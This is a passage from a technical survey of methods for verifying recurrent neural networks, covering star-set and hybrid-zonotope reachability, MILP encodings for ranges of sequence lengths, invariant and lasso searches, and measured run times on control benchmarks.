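Each of n hidden units can double the number of stars at each step, so there can be up to 2^(Tn) stars after T steps. If the output layer has p ReLUs, they can split each star again, giving up to 2^(Tn+p). The splits in the output layer do not carry over to the next step, because the next step uses only the hidden states.

Each star stays fairly small, with Tm predicate variables, one for every input number so far, and at most T(n + q) + p constraints, where q is the largest number of constraints on the input at any one step. But the number of stars can grow quickly. In the one-unit network, every on/off pattern can occur, so there are 32 stars after five steps and 1,048,576 after 20, although their union is just the interval [0, 60].

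Real networks can do much better or nearly as badly, depending on the input. Tran and colleagues counted the stars in the output set of a small speaker-recognition network for 25 input sequences, with changes of up to 0.01 allowed in each number:

| Input sequence | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No. 8 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| No. 10 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
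| No. 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 |

The counts for no. 10 are powers of two and are consistent with doubling every second step. Those for no. 24 are all Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step. This pattern arises, for example, when a unit that is on can stay on or turn off at the next step, but a unit that is off must turn on. Both growth rates are well below the worst case but still exponential. With 40 numbers per input, each of the 4,181 stars also has 800 predicate variables.

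### Stars compared with binary variables

Each star corresponds to one setting of the binary variables in the mixed-integer program. For the one-unit network over five steps, the recursive program has 21 variables, five of them binary. The exact star method instead produces 32 stars with five variables each.

The solver can often rule out many settings at once. As shown earlier, it needs no search to rule out h_5 ≥ 16, whereas the star method builds all 32 stars before checking the claim. But the star method needs only linear programs, and it can reuse the stored stars to check a second claim about the same inputs or to continue to step 6.

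Propagating sets without unrolling avoids building a feed-forward network for a chosen number of time steps. The work per step still grows, because every star includes the inputs of all earlier steps.

### An earlier method with polytopes

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), Zhang, Shinn and colleagues propagated exact sets through an RNN with seven hidden units and 110 time steps. They had trained the network on a psychology task in which a viewer decides whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right.

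They stored each piece of the reachable set as a polytope, with a list of corners and a list of faces. At each step, a mixed-integer solver listed the on/off patterns possible within a piece. The program then cut the piece along those patterns, applied each pattern's linear map to the corners, and rebuilt the faces. When there were too many pieces, it could replace those with a common parent by their convex hull, and return to the exact pieces if the hull was too large to settle the claim. It could also look for an inductive invariant and stop propagating the piece inside the invariant.

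Zhang and colleagues compared this with an existing star-set tool on 30 claims that the network picks the right direction, with a limit of 100 minutes per claim. Exact stars settled 19 claims, polytopes 23, and polytopes with invariants 27. On eight of the harder claims, the number of pieces grew rapidly, and exact stars settled none while polytopes with invariants settled all eight. On three others, the number of faces grew rapidly, reaching 100,000 within 15 steps. No polytope variant finished on these, but the star-set tool took half a second on average.

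Stars avoid the second problem because they constrain the coefficients, so the method never has to list the faces of the set of states. But the search for an invariant depends on testing whether one star contains another, and that test requires converting them to faces and corners.

### Keeping a single star

Tran and colleagues also give an approximate method that never splits a star. For each unstable unit, whose input lies between l and u, the method adds a predicate variable y for the output and constrains it with the three sides of the triangle from the relaxed mixed-integer program. (The paper's text gives one side as y ≤ 0, but its algorithm correctly has y ≥ 0.) A layer of n units adds at most n variables and 3n constraints, so the star grows linearly with the number of steps. With the same bounds, the method describes the same states as the relaxed program, so it returns "unknown"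 where the exact method would return a counterexample.

Constructing the triangles requires values for l and u. Computing a tight range for one unit requires solving two linear programs over the whole star. A quick estimate uses only the lower and upper limits of each predicate variable and ignores the constraints that link the variables. The relaxation factor sets how many units get only the estimate, from none at 0% to all at 100%.

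In the earlier network with two inputs and one recurrent unit z, the estimate gives a limit of 3 on z_3, the same as intervals do. The linear programs lower this limit to 1.5, as linear bounds did. On a set of speaker-recognition networks, raising the percentage from 0% to 100% reduced the number of proved claims from 2,463 to 1,978 out of 2,850.

Between the two extremes, the method is meant to reserve the linear programs for the units with the largest triangles. Two details in the printed algorithm conflict with this aim. First, it tightens a share of the units equal to the relaxation factor, but the definition requires it to tighten the remaining share. Second, it ranks the units by u(u − l)/2, which is the area of a larger triangle with corners (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u), whereas the relaxation's own triangle has area −lu/2. A unit with the range [−0.1, 3] therefore scores 4.65 and one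 with the range [−2, 2] scores 4, although their relaxation triangles have areas of 0.15 and 2. Neither detail affects soundness, but an implementer should correct both.

### Sparse stars

Even a single star becomes large over many steps, and many of the entries it stores are zeros. Once a triangle relaxation replaces a unit's output with a new variable, the older variables have zeros in that unit's row of the basis vectors and affect its output only through the constraints.

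Zhang and Xu cite sparse star sets as an improvement in scalability. In *StarV*, their 2025 paper on a verification tool, Tran, Choi and colleagues explain that a sparse star leaves out dependent basis vectors and stores the constraint matrix in a compressed format. The tool can also remove predicate variables according to their depth level, which saves memory but makes the set looser.

The paper tests sparse stars on an LSTM and a GRU that classify digit images, using planes to bound the products of the gates. When linear programs computed the ranges, sparse stars proved the most images robust. The bound propagation tool AutoLirpa did as well at low noise but fell behind as the noise increased, and POPQORN performed worst. With estimated ranges and the most aggressive removal of variables, sparse stars proved fewer images robust than in any other setting. All these sequences had only two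 time steps, so the results are weak evidence about long ones. The paper measures memory use only for a related representation for image networks.

### When two sets share variables

The Minkowski sum combines every hidden state with every input, so in a closed loop or with several recurrent layers it has the same flaw as the separate sets described earlier. Tran and colleagues write their algorithm for a single recurrent layer, and they tested the exact version on a network with only one such layer.

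Zhang and Xu solve this problem for closed loops in which both the controller and its environment are ReLU RNNs. They stack the two into one network with several recurrent layers and feed the network's output back as its next input.

They represent sets as hybrid zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, its generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose coefficients must be −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the coefficients. One hybrid zonotope can therefore consist of separate pieces. For example, the numbers g + 2d, with g between −1 and 1 and d equal to −1 or 1, form the two intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3].

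Each unstable ReLU adds one binary generator, four continuous generators and three equations to a hybrid zonotope. At that rate, 20 steps of the one-unit network add 20 binary generators, 80 continuous generators and 60 equations to a single set, whereas the exact star method needs over a million stars. The hybrid zonotope still encodes the separate cases, and checking whether it is empty requires solving a mixed-integer program, so this representation is much closer to RMILP than to a list of stars.

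Zhang and Xu use what they call a constrained product to join a layer's previous state to the new output of the layer below. The product pairs two values only if the same coefficients produce both, meaning that both come from the same starting state. In the earlier closed loop, this gives the line segment s_1 = 3 − h_1 rather than the whole square. They prove that the resulting sets are exact for any number of layers and steps. The method also needs bounds on each ReLU's input, for which they use CROWN.

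### A limit on binary generators

To keep the mixed-integer programs manageable, the user can set a limit N_b on the number of binary generators that ReLUs add. The method ranks all unstable ReLUs across layers and steps by the area of their triangles, encodes the top N_b exactly, and relaxes the rest. A higher limit never gives a larger set, and a limit that covers all the unstable ReLUs gives the exact set.

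The choice of which ReLUs to keep exact can decide whether a proof succeeds. In the one-unit network, the claim is again that h_5 reaches 7 only if some input was positive, with bounds computed for all inputs in [−3, 3]. If the method relaxes all five ReLUs, h_5 can reach 7.5 with all inputs at zero, and the proof fails. The triangle at step t has area 4.5t, which is largest at step 5, so with N_b = 1 the method keeps that ReLU exact. This lowers the maximum of h_5 to 6 and proves the claim. Keeping the ReLU at step 1 exact instead would lower the maximum only to 7, and the proof would still fail. In this case the wide triangles at later steps loosen the bound more than the early ones, even though an early error passes through more steps.

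Relaxing a ReLU makes its binary generator continuous but does not remove it. With N_t unstable ReLUs up to step t, the ReLUs therefore contribute 5N_t generators in total and 3N_t equations, whatever the limit. Relaxation reduces the number of cases to search but not the size of the set's representation.

### Forward and backward sets

For each step, Zhang and Xu compute a state-pair set, which pairs every permitted starting state with the state it leads to at that step. To find the forward reachable set, the states reachable from a smaller starting set, they keep the pairs whose first entry lies in that smaller set and take the second entries. To find the backward reachable set, the starting states that lead to a given target, they keep the pairs whose second entry lies in the target and take the first entries.

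In the closed loop with s_0 in [−3, 3], the pairs after one step satisfy s_1 = 3 − max(0, s_0). Going forward, starting states between 1 and 2 lead to states between 1 and 2. Going backward, the target [2.5, 3] gives all starting states from −3 to 0.5. After two steps every pair has s_2 = 0, so the backward set of s_2 > 1 is empty. This proves the earlier claim that the state is at most 1 after two steps.

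For a safety claim, let the starting set and the unsafe set have no state in common. All runs avoid the unsafe set up to step T if either of these conditions holds:

- At every step up to T, the forward set of the starting states does not meet the unsafe set.
- At every step up to T, the backward set of the unsafe states does not meet the starting set.

When the sets are exact, each condition holds if and only if the system is safe up to step T. Relaxing the ReLUs can make the sets too large, so the conditions are then sufficient for safety but not necessary.

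Zhang and Xu generally prefer the forward check because a small starting set keeps more ReLUs stable. The backward check usually begins with pairs for the whole range of states under consideration. The backward check is more useful after a failed proof, because an exact backward set contains all the starting states that lead to the violation, and one can run the network from any of them.

### The numerical examples

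Zhang and Xu's smaller example is an RNN with ten hidden units that imitates a simple moving object and its controller. They computed the forward set at step 5 for five values of the limit N_b, and the set shrank as N_b increased.

The other example has two carts joined by springs and dampers. An RNN with four hidden units stands in for the carts and one with eight for their controller, so the results apply to the carts themselves only as far as the first network is accurate. The starting set is a small box of positions and velocities. Zhang and Xu count it as step 1, so step 5 comes after four transitions of 0.1 seconds each:

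| Step | Unstable ReLUs so far | On/off combinations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 512 |

The 12 hidden units make 48 hidden ReLUs over four transitions, of which nine were unstable. With N_b = 9 the sets were exact, and in the set for step 5 the nine unstable ReLUs account for 9 binary generators, 36 continuous generators and 27 equations. With N_b = 2 the sets enclosed the exact ones, and the same ReLUs account for 2 binary generators, 43 continuous generators and 27 equations. Zhang and Xu then chose an unsafe region and computed the backward set of starting states that reach it at step 5. They report no run times, and an example with four transitions and nine unstable ReLUs is too small to show how the method scales.

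Two details of this example need correcting. The paper assumes a ReLU on the output layer as well, but that network could not produce the negative velocities in the unsafe region. The output layer must have been linear, or the values rescaled. The paper also writes the set of unsafe runs as a product of the separate sets for steps 1 to 5. That product includes sequences that take one state from one run and the next state from another, which is the same error that the constrained product prevents. The paper's earlier general definition is correct, because it requires each state to follow from the one before.

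## Proving a property for a range of lengths, or for every length

Designers rarely know in advance how long a sentence or a sensor log will be, so a property of an RNN often has to hold for every length from T_min to T_max. A recursive program or a series of reachable sets built for T_max already contains the states for all shorter lengths, and a verifier can use these in several ways to check the whole range.

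### Covering every length in a range

The simplest method is to run a separate query for each length. NNV's *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a tutorial for a verification tool that uses star sets, checks a classifier this way at lengths 5, 10, 15 and 20. At each length T, the script repeats one input vector T times, lets every number in every copy vary by up to 0.01, and checks whether the label can change. Proofs at these four lengths don't cover others, such as 6 and 13. The script also recomputes the label it treats as correct at each length, so a network could label the same input differently at 5 and 10 steps and still pass both tests.

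Checking a property for every length from 5 to 20 takes 16 queries. If each query encodes all its time steps separately, the 16 programs contain 200 hidden-state vectors in total. A recursive program that grows by one time step at a time encodes only 20, the number in the longest run, though the solver still has 16 problems to solve. Because this approach checks shorter lengths first, the first violation it finds is also the shortest.

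A single program can also cover the whole range if the solver chooses the stopping step. Give each permitted length T a binary variable e_T, require these variables to add up to 1, and define the final state z by

- z ≤ h_T + M(1 − e_T)
- z ≥ h_T − M(1 − e_T)

for each permitted T, where M is at least as large as any possible difference between z and h_T. When e_T = 1, z equals h_T, and the constraints for the other lengths have no effect. Take the one-unit network h_t = max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t) with inputs in [1, 3], and the claim that the final state is at least 5 at lengths 4 and 5. With M = 15, the smallest z is 4, at e_4 = 1 and four inputs of 1. The counterexample thus includes the length at which the claim fails.

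The relaxed program is loose, because fractional values of e_T let z differ from every h_T. Once the solver has branched on every e_T, it is back to solving the separate problems, one for each length. The program also contains the steps after the stopping step, so every run must be able to continue to T_max. If an environment has no next state after a crash, the program leaves out runs that end in a crash before T_max.

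Set propagation needs no selector variables. The third version of NNV accepts a range of lengths from T_min to T_max and uses the union of the reachable sets for all of them. One pass to T_max produces all of these sets. The verifier should check each set separately, because merging them into a single shape can add states that the network never reaches at those lengths. For example, with inputs in [2.9, 3], the one-unit network's state lies in [5.8, 6] after two steps and in [8.7, 9] after three. The smallest interval containing both sets, [5.8, 9], includes all the values between 6.5 and 8, which the state never takes at either length.

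### Why padding with zeros can change the answer

Training software often adds zeros to the end of shorter sequences so that all have the same length. If a verifier does the same, the hidden state goes on changing after the real input has ended. On a zero input, the update is

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_(t-1) + b)

which generally differs from h_(t-1). The one-unit network happens to be an exception, since its recurrent weight is 1 and it has no constant.

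If the recurrent weight is 0.5 instead, then h_t = max(0, 0.5·h_(t-1) + x_t). An input of 3 gives a state of 3, and two zeros after it reduce the state to 0.75. For inputs in [−3, 3], the claim "the final state is at most 1" is therefore false at length 1, but a verifier that pads each one-step sequence with two zeros returns "true". Adding a constant b to the update can cause the opposite error. With a recurrent weight of 1 and b = 1, an input of 3 gives a state of 4, and two zeros after it raise the state to 6. The claim "the final state is at most 4" is true at length 1, but the padded query produces a false counterexample.

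The remedy is to hold the state fixed once the sequence ends, which deep-learning libraries call masking. In a MILP, a binary variable p_t is 1 while the sequence lasts. The constraint p_t ≤ p_(t-1) prevents the sequence from restarting, and p_t = 1 for every step up to T_min. Big-M constraints set h_t to the ordinary update when p_t = 1 and to h_(t-1) when p_t = 0. In the example with weight 0.5, the state stays at 3. Selecting the stopping step with e_T reads the state before any padding, so it gives the same answer, and it needs fewer constraints. However, if the deployed system pads with zeros and keeps updating the state, the padded run is the right one to verify.

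A specification can have its own padding rule. In *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Liang, Liu and colleagues verify formulas about whole input and output sequences. Each query has one fixed length, which is 3 or 6 in their tests, and the network runs for exactly that many steps. But a formula can refer to positions past the end of a sequence, where the value is taken to be 0. On the sequence 1, 2, 3, the formula "every value is smaller than the next" is therefore false, because 3 is not smaller than 0. Liang and colleagues leave unbounded input lengths to future work.

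Pal and colleagues verify networks that read a window of sensor data whose length can vary. The networks are convolutional and carry no hidden state. A fully connected layer applies the same weights at each time step, and a convolution slides a short filter along the series, so both accept a window of any size. All the windows in their reported tests have 30 steps. On their battery network, verification took 0.7 seconds when noise affected one sensor at the last step only, and 21 seconds when it affected that sensor at all 30 steps. The robustness scores were the same in both cases.

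### When the output length is the property

Unlike a network that only reads a sequence, one that generates a sequence also determines its length. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, verify that such a network stops before its output gets too long. In one of their attacks, random changes to a six-token sentence made a translation network produce 312 tokens. Outputs this long waste computation and can break software that expects a short answer.

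The method applies to networks that describe images. A feed-forward part turns the image into a vector, and an RNN then produces one token at a time. At each step the RNN picks the token with the highest score and uses it as the next input, until it picks a special end token. The property to prove is that the output ends within K steps for every permitted image.

To write this as a MILP, Wang and colleagues unroll the RNN for K steps and encode each choice of token. Let o_y be the score of token y, l_y a lower bound on it, and u the largest upper bound on any score. Each token gets a binary variable d_y, and these add up to 1. For every token y,

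- o_max ≥ o_y
- o_max ≤ o_y + (u − l_y)(1 − d_y)

The token with d_y = 1 must therefore have the highest score. The next input is the sum of the tokens' vectors, each multiplied by its d_y. The vectors are constants, so this sum is linear.

At each step, the program measures how far the best other token leads the end token, and the solver maximises the smallest lead over the K steps. If the maximum is positive, some image keeps the network writing for all K steps. If it is negative, the end token wins at some step in every run. One query therefore covers all shorter outputs without selector variables, and the steps after an early end token do no harm, because the smallest lead is already negative. (The paper describes the search both as one for outputs of length "at least K" and as one for outputs longer than K, so an implementer has to decide whether the end token counts.)

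Wang and colleagues tested this on a network with 32 ReLU hidden units that lists the one to three handwritten digits in a picture. Given 30 minutes per image, the solver proved that small pixel changes could not make the list longer than the correct one. For larger changes, it ran out of time on many images. Their attacks did not lengthen any output with changes of up to 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, but changes of 0.1 turned the output "6, 1" into "6, 1, 1". Wang and colleagues also attacked the translation network and a larger captioning network, which both use LSTMs, but did not verify them.

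### Replacing memory with a bound on it

All the programs above grow with T_max. Jacoby and colleagues avoid this growth by encoding a single step at an unspecified time t. Their snapshot network is a feed-forward network with only one more node than the RNN. Each stored memory value becomes an input, and so does t, which is a real number between 1 and T_max. A bound that depends on t limits the memory values.

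In the one-unit network with inputs in [−3, 3], the memory m at step t holds h_(t-1), which is at most 3(t − 1). To test whether the state can reach 16 within five steps, the verifier looks for a solution to

- −3 ≤ x ≤ 3
- 1 ≤ t ≤ 5
- m ≤ 3(t − 1)
- max(0, m + x) ≥ 16

Since m is at most 12, the sum is at most 15, so no solution exists. A different T_max changes only one number in the second line.

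The method is sound but incomplete, because the constraints can allow memory values that no run produces. If every input is 3, the state is always a multiple of 3, but the bound allows m = 1, which gives a state of 4. The basic version also requires the same input and output conditions at every step, although Jacoby and colleagues show that the conditions can change linearly with t.

The bound itself needs a proof. First, at t = 1, the memory and 3(t − 1) are both 0, so the bound holds. The verifier then assumes m ≤ 3(t − 1) and looks for a single step that produces a state above 3t. None exists, since m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. This second test doesn't need an upper limit on t, so the bound holds at every length. But a bound that grows with t can prove a fixed limit such as 16 only for finitely many steps.

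A bound can be true and still fail the one-step test. In their appendix, Jacoby and colleagues add a second recurrent unit that sums the states of the first, and they propose 9(t − 1) as a bound on its memory. This bound is true for five steps, since the second state is then at most 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45. The one-step test fails at t = 4 because a memory of 27 plus an output of 12 from the first unit gives 39, which exceeds the next step's limit of 36. The smallest slope that passes every test up to step 5 is 12, which allows a state of 63 at that step. The quadratic bound 3t(t − 1)/2 passes and gives exactly 45, but the snapshot method relies on linear constraints because most feed-forward verifiers support them.

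### Searching for a bound that is tight enough

For a layer with one memory unit, Jacoby and colleagues use binary search to look for an upper bound of the form α(t − 1), and look for a lower bound in the same way. α is too small if the one-step test fails, and too large if the test succeeds but the bound doesn't prove the property. In the example, any α of at least 3 passes the one-step test, and the proof that the state stays below 16 needs 4α + 3 < 16, so α must be below 3.25. Starting from the range −16 to 16, the binary search goes through 0, 8, 4 and 2 before succeeding at 3.

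When a layer has several units, changing one bound can invalidate another. Take two units that compute ReLU(m_1 + m_2 − x) and ReLU(−m_1 + m_2 + x), with x in [−3, 3]. Slopes of 8 and 0 satisfy the test for the first unit but not for the second, whose state can reach 3 at the first step. Raising the second slope to 3 fixes that, but at t = 3 the first unit can now reach 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, above its limit of 24. (The paper raises the second slope only to 2 and concludes that the first bound fails within three steps. At that slope it still holds at step 3, where the sum is 23.)

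Jacoby and colleagues therefore compute all the slopes of a layer together with a MILP that minimises the total gap between upper and lower slopes. To tighten the result, they solve it again with a constraint that forces each slope to improve slightly. The MILP contains every time step up to T_max, but only for one layer at a time, and it was never the slowest part of their tests.

RnnVerify's developers compared it with RNSVerify on a small speaker-recognition network. Both tools proved every query in the main comparison, but RNSVerify's run time rose much faster with the number of steps. At 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

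RNSVerify could not process the six larger networks, which had up to eight memory units per layer. Jacoby and colleagues ran RnnVerify on these networks with 25 inputs and every length from 2 to 20, a total of 2,850 queries. It proved 1,919 of them and left 931 undecided, with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. The number of inputs proved robust fell from 25 at two steps to 5 at three and 2 at four for the network with one layer of eight memory units, but stayed at 25 at every length for the network with one layer of two. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds grow with the time step t, while the actual values usually do not.

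### Checking "always C" backwards

Proving that C always holds in a closed loop requires a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Hosseini and Lomuscio test whether C itself is such a set. Their 2023 algorithm works from the network's last layer to its first and computes a set of hidden values for each recurrent layer. From these sets and the observations possible in C, it computes a set of actions, *acts*, meant to contain every action the agent could take at any time while the environment stays in C. A MILP solver then checks whether any state in C, combined with any action in *acts*, leads out of C. If none does, a run that starts in C never leaves it.

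Suppose the one-unit network has a recurrent weight of 0.5 and the environment's next state is 3 − h/2. As long as the observations lie in [0, 3], the hidden state stays in [0, 6], because 0.5·6 + 3 = 6. The environment's next state is then also in [0, 3], which proves that the environment never leaves this range.

The algorithm fails on the earlier closed loop, in which the recurrent weight is 1 and the next state is 3 − h, even though s stays in [0, 3] forever if the loop starts with s_0 in [0, 3] and h_0 = 0. It fails because *acts* has to cover every sequence of observations from C, including those the environment would never produce. Three observations of 3 give an action of 9, which leads to a state of −6. The proof needs a joint set, such as all pairs with s ≥ 0, h ≥ 0 and s + h ≤ 3. From any such pair, the next hidden state is s + h and the next environment state is 3 − (s + h). Both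 are nonnegative and add to 3, so the new pair is in the set.

Hosseini and Lomuscio claim only that the algorithm is sound, so the answer "False" means only that the algorithm did not prove the property. They report no experiments with the algorithm. The printed version has two errors. It sets the network's output set to C, but the network outputs actions and C contains environment states. It also never checks that the starting states lie in C.

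### Why no algorithm settles every unbounded claim

Bounded claims are decidable, but Hosseini and colleagues prove that unbounded claims are undecidable in general. Their proof uses earlier results that an RNN can simulate any computer program. They connect such an RNN to an environment that returns each action as the next observation. Deciding whether the first output eventually exceeds a constant c between 0 and 1 can then be equivalent to deciding a question about the simulated program that no algorithm can decide in every case. Therefore, no algorithm can decide all unbounded claims about RNN agents.

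This doesn't rule out proofs of individual claims. Hosseini and colleagues use three methods, each of which can settle some claims and returns "unknown" on the rest. The simplest examines runs of up to k steps. It can refute "always C" by finding a violation, or prove "eventually C" by showing that every run reaches C within k steps. The other two look for an inductive invariant or a repeating path.

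### Growing and shrinking invariants

One way to find an invariant is to start from the permitted starting states and add the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the states collected so far form the minimal invariant, the smallest set that contains the starting states and that no step can leave. In the closed loop with next state 3 − h and s_0 in [−3, 3], the only pair reachable after two steps is s = 0 and h = 3, which was already reachable after one. The search therefore stops, which proves that s always stays between −3 and 3.

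The other search starts from every state in the model, reachable or not, and applies the step repeatedly. As long as no step leads out of the model's state space, each new set lies inside the previous one. If the set at depth t satisfies C, every run satisfies C from step t onward, so only the earlier steps need checking. Hosseini and colleagues call the result a maximal invariant.

The network h_t = max(0, 0.5·h_(t-1) + x_t), with inputs in [−3, 3] and states allowed from 0 to 10, needs the second search:

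| Depth | States reachable from h_0 = 0 | States reachable from anywhere in [0, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [0, 10] |
| 1 | [0, 3] | [0, 8] |
| 2 | [0, 4.5] | [0, 7] |
| 3 | [0, 5.25] | [0, 6.5] |

The sets in the middle column keep growing towards 6, so the first search never stops. The second search proves "h is always at most 7" from its set at depth 2. Neither search can prove the true claim "h is always at most 6", because the sets in the right-hand column approach 6 without reaching it. However, a single one-step test can confirm that [0, 6] is an invariant.

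The growing search is also harder to automate than it looks. A MILP solver determines whether a solution exists, whereas this search has to establish that every newly reached state also appears in some earlier set, and that is a harder kind of question. (The printed algorithm tests C only from step 1, so the user should test the starting states separately.)

### Repeating paths

To refute "eventually C", a verifier has to find a run that avoids C forever. A lasso is a run that avoids C and returns to an earlier state, so it can repeat the same cycle forever. In the same closed loop, the start s_0 = 0 gives the environment states 0, 3, 0, 0, with hidden states 0, 0, 3, 3. The environment and hidden states at step 3 both equal those at step 2, so this run stays at s = 0 forever and refutes the claim "s eventually falls to −1". The comparison must include the hidden state because the environment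 is also at 0 at the start, but there the hidden state is 0 and the next environment state is 3.

The printed algorithm computes the set of states reachable at each step by runs that have avoided C, and returns "False" if two of these sets overlap. However, two sets can overlap even if no run repeats a state. Suppose a state x starts in [0, 2] and increases by 1 at every step. After one step it lies in [1, 3], which overlaps the starting set, so the algorithm returns "False" for "x eventually reaches 10", although every run gets there. The definition in the paper's text is correct, since it requires a single path to return to its own earlier state. RMILP can express this requirement directly, as a linear equation between the states at two steps.

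The search must use exact sets, since bound propagation could produce a repetition that no real run has. The search can also fail to refute a false claim. For example, if x starts at 1 and halves at each step, it never reaches 0 and never repeats a value, so no lasso refutes "x eventually reaches 0".

The methods can give these verdicts:

| Method | "Always C" | "Eventually C" |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of up to k steps | false | true |
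| Lasso | none | false |
| Invariant | true | false |

An invariant refutes "eventually C" by proving that every run always avoids C. A lasso needs only one such run.

### The Cart Pole and Pendulum tests

Hosseini and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated control tasks. They used piecewise-linear approximations of the environments and allowed up to 10,000 seconds per claim. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The claim is that the pole's angle never exceeds a limit and the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre, though the condition as printed limits the tilt in only one direction. They tested four angle limits, π/40, π/30, π/20 and π/10, and searched for invariants up to depth 9.

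The agent with one layer of 16 units violated all four claims within the first two steps, and each violation took under 3 seconds to find. The agent with two layers of 16 satisfied all four, and each proof took at most 12 seconds. For the agent with one layer of 32, the search found a minimal invariant at depth 3 and proved the strictest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds. It took 7,571 seconds at π/20 and ran out of time at π/30 and π/10.

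The proof at π/40 also proves the other three claims, since their limits are larger. The long searches are also hard to explain from the algorithm, because its test for a minimal invariant does not depend on the limit. A search that ends at depth 3 for π/40 should end at the same depth for the other limits.

In Pendulum, the claim is that the free end eventually reaches a height of at least 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, where 1 is upright. The maximum depth was 20. The times and search depths were:

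| Agent | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10 | 60 s, depth 15 | 32 s, depth 13 | 86 s, depth 19 | 183 s, depth 20 |
| One layer of 20 | 2,156 s, depth 19 | 6,903 s, depth 20 | 5,314 s, depth 20 | 6,012 s, depth 20 |
| Two layers of 10 | 8,626 s, depth 18 | time-out | time-out | time-out |

Hosseini and colleagues report that the agent with one layer of 10 performed worst. It was, however, by far the quickest to analyse. Because of the three time-outs, it is unknown whether the two-layer agent always reaches the greater heights.

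If the depths in the top row are those at which the search found a lasso, they are inconsistent. A run that stays below 0.90 forever also stays below 0.95, so a lasso at step 13 for the lower height would also refute the claim for the higher one by step 13, rather than at step 19. Any "False" in these results also depends on whether the implementation searched for a single repeating run or, as in the printed algorithm, only for overlapping sets.

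## Measured run times and what they compare

Three main experiments compare the run times of these methods, but only the 2025 Lunar Lander test compares unrolling with the recursive encoding. The 2019 pendulum test compares two ways of unrolling, and the 2023 speaker-recognition test compares unrolling with star sets and invariants.

### Pendulum: two ways of unrolling

Akintunde and colleagues timed Input on Start and Input on Demand on their pendulum agent, which has 16 hidden units and pushes with a force of −1 or 1 at each step. The pendulum starts upright or up to π/64 radians to the right, either at rest or moving further right at up to 0.3 radians per second. The claim is that after T steps it is no more than ε to the left of upright, for four values of ε. They used a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory and reported the time that Gurobi, the solver, spent on each program. They mention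 no time limit. The times in seconds for the loosest and tightest values of ε were:

| T | Input on Start, π/10 | Input on Demand, π/10 | Input on Start, π/70 | Input on Demand, π/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.197 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.247 | 0.552 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2.578 | 2.176 | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 20.57 | 10.04 | 0.663 | 0.294 |
| 6 | 73.97 | 13.99 | 23.99 | 0.359 |
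| 7 | 54.30 | 31.93 | 207.8 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 693.2 | 0.689 | 243.3 | 0.703 |

At eight steps and ε = π/10, Input on Start took about 1,000 times as long as Input on Demand, although its program had only 2.2 times as many variables. Input on Demand was faster for 25 of the 32 combinations of T and ε, tied for two, and slower for five, though Akintunde and colleagues conclude that it is faster in all cases. The five slower cases were all at two or three steps, and the differences, at most 0.3 seconds, are too small to mean much. At one step, the two constructions give programs of the same size, yet Input on Start took 14 times as long at ε = π/10.

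The claim probably becomes false at eight steps, where the run time falls to 0.689 seconds from 31.93 at seven. If the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent applies a force of −1 at every step, the standard equations of this simulated pendulum give an angle of −0.046 radians after three steps, as in the run that RNSVerify returned. The angle is −0.079 after four steps, −0.123 after five, −0.248 after seven and −0.334 after eight. The four limits are 0.045, 0.063, 0.105 and 0.314 radians, so this run crosses them at steps 3, 4, 5 and 8, which are exactly the steps where Input on Demand's times drop.

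No permitted start or sequence of pushes takes the pendulum further left, so each claim is true until this run crosses its limit. If the agent does keep pushing left, each claim is false from then on, so half of the 32 claims are true. On the true claims, from two steps onward, Input on Demand ranged from slightly slower than Input on Start to about five times as fast. On the false claims, Input on Demand always finished within 0.71 seconds, while Input on Start took between 3 and 693 seconds once the runs reached six steps. The thousandfold speedup therefore applies only to finding counterexamples.

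### Lunar Lander: unrolling against recursion

Hosseini and colleagues trained an agent with two recurrent layers of 32 units to land a simulated spacecraft in uncertain wind. The agent observes the craft's position and tilt and whether each leg touches the ground, and it fires one of three engines or none. The claim is that after T steps the tilt is below π/30, π/20 or π/10. All runs used a 16-core workstation with 256 GB of memory and a limit of 10,000 seconds. Each range in the table gives the times in seconds for the three limits:

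| T | Unrolling (RNSVerify) | Recursive encoding alone | Recursive encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 2 | 195–211 | 12.5–19.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 25.6–28.9 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 4 | 1,725–1,829 | 49–60 | 33–39 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | time-out | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | time-out | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | time-out | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

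At five steps, unrolling took about 100 times as long as the recursive encoding, and at six or more steps it never finished. This is the best direct evidence for the recursive encoding, but repeated hidden states cannot explain the whole gap, because unrolling was already three to four times slower at one step. At that length, both methods encode one pass through the network and one transition of the environment, and RNSVerify, the unrolling implementation, repeats no hidden state until the second action. The one-step difference may come from how the two implementations write their constraints or from the problem they give the solver, since RNSVerify looks for any violation while RMILP, the recursive implementation, maximises. If the one-step difference applied at every length, repeated states would account for a factor of about 25 at five steps rather than 100.

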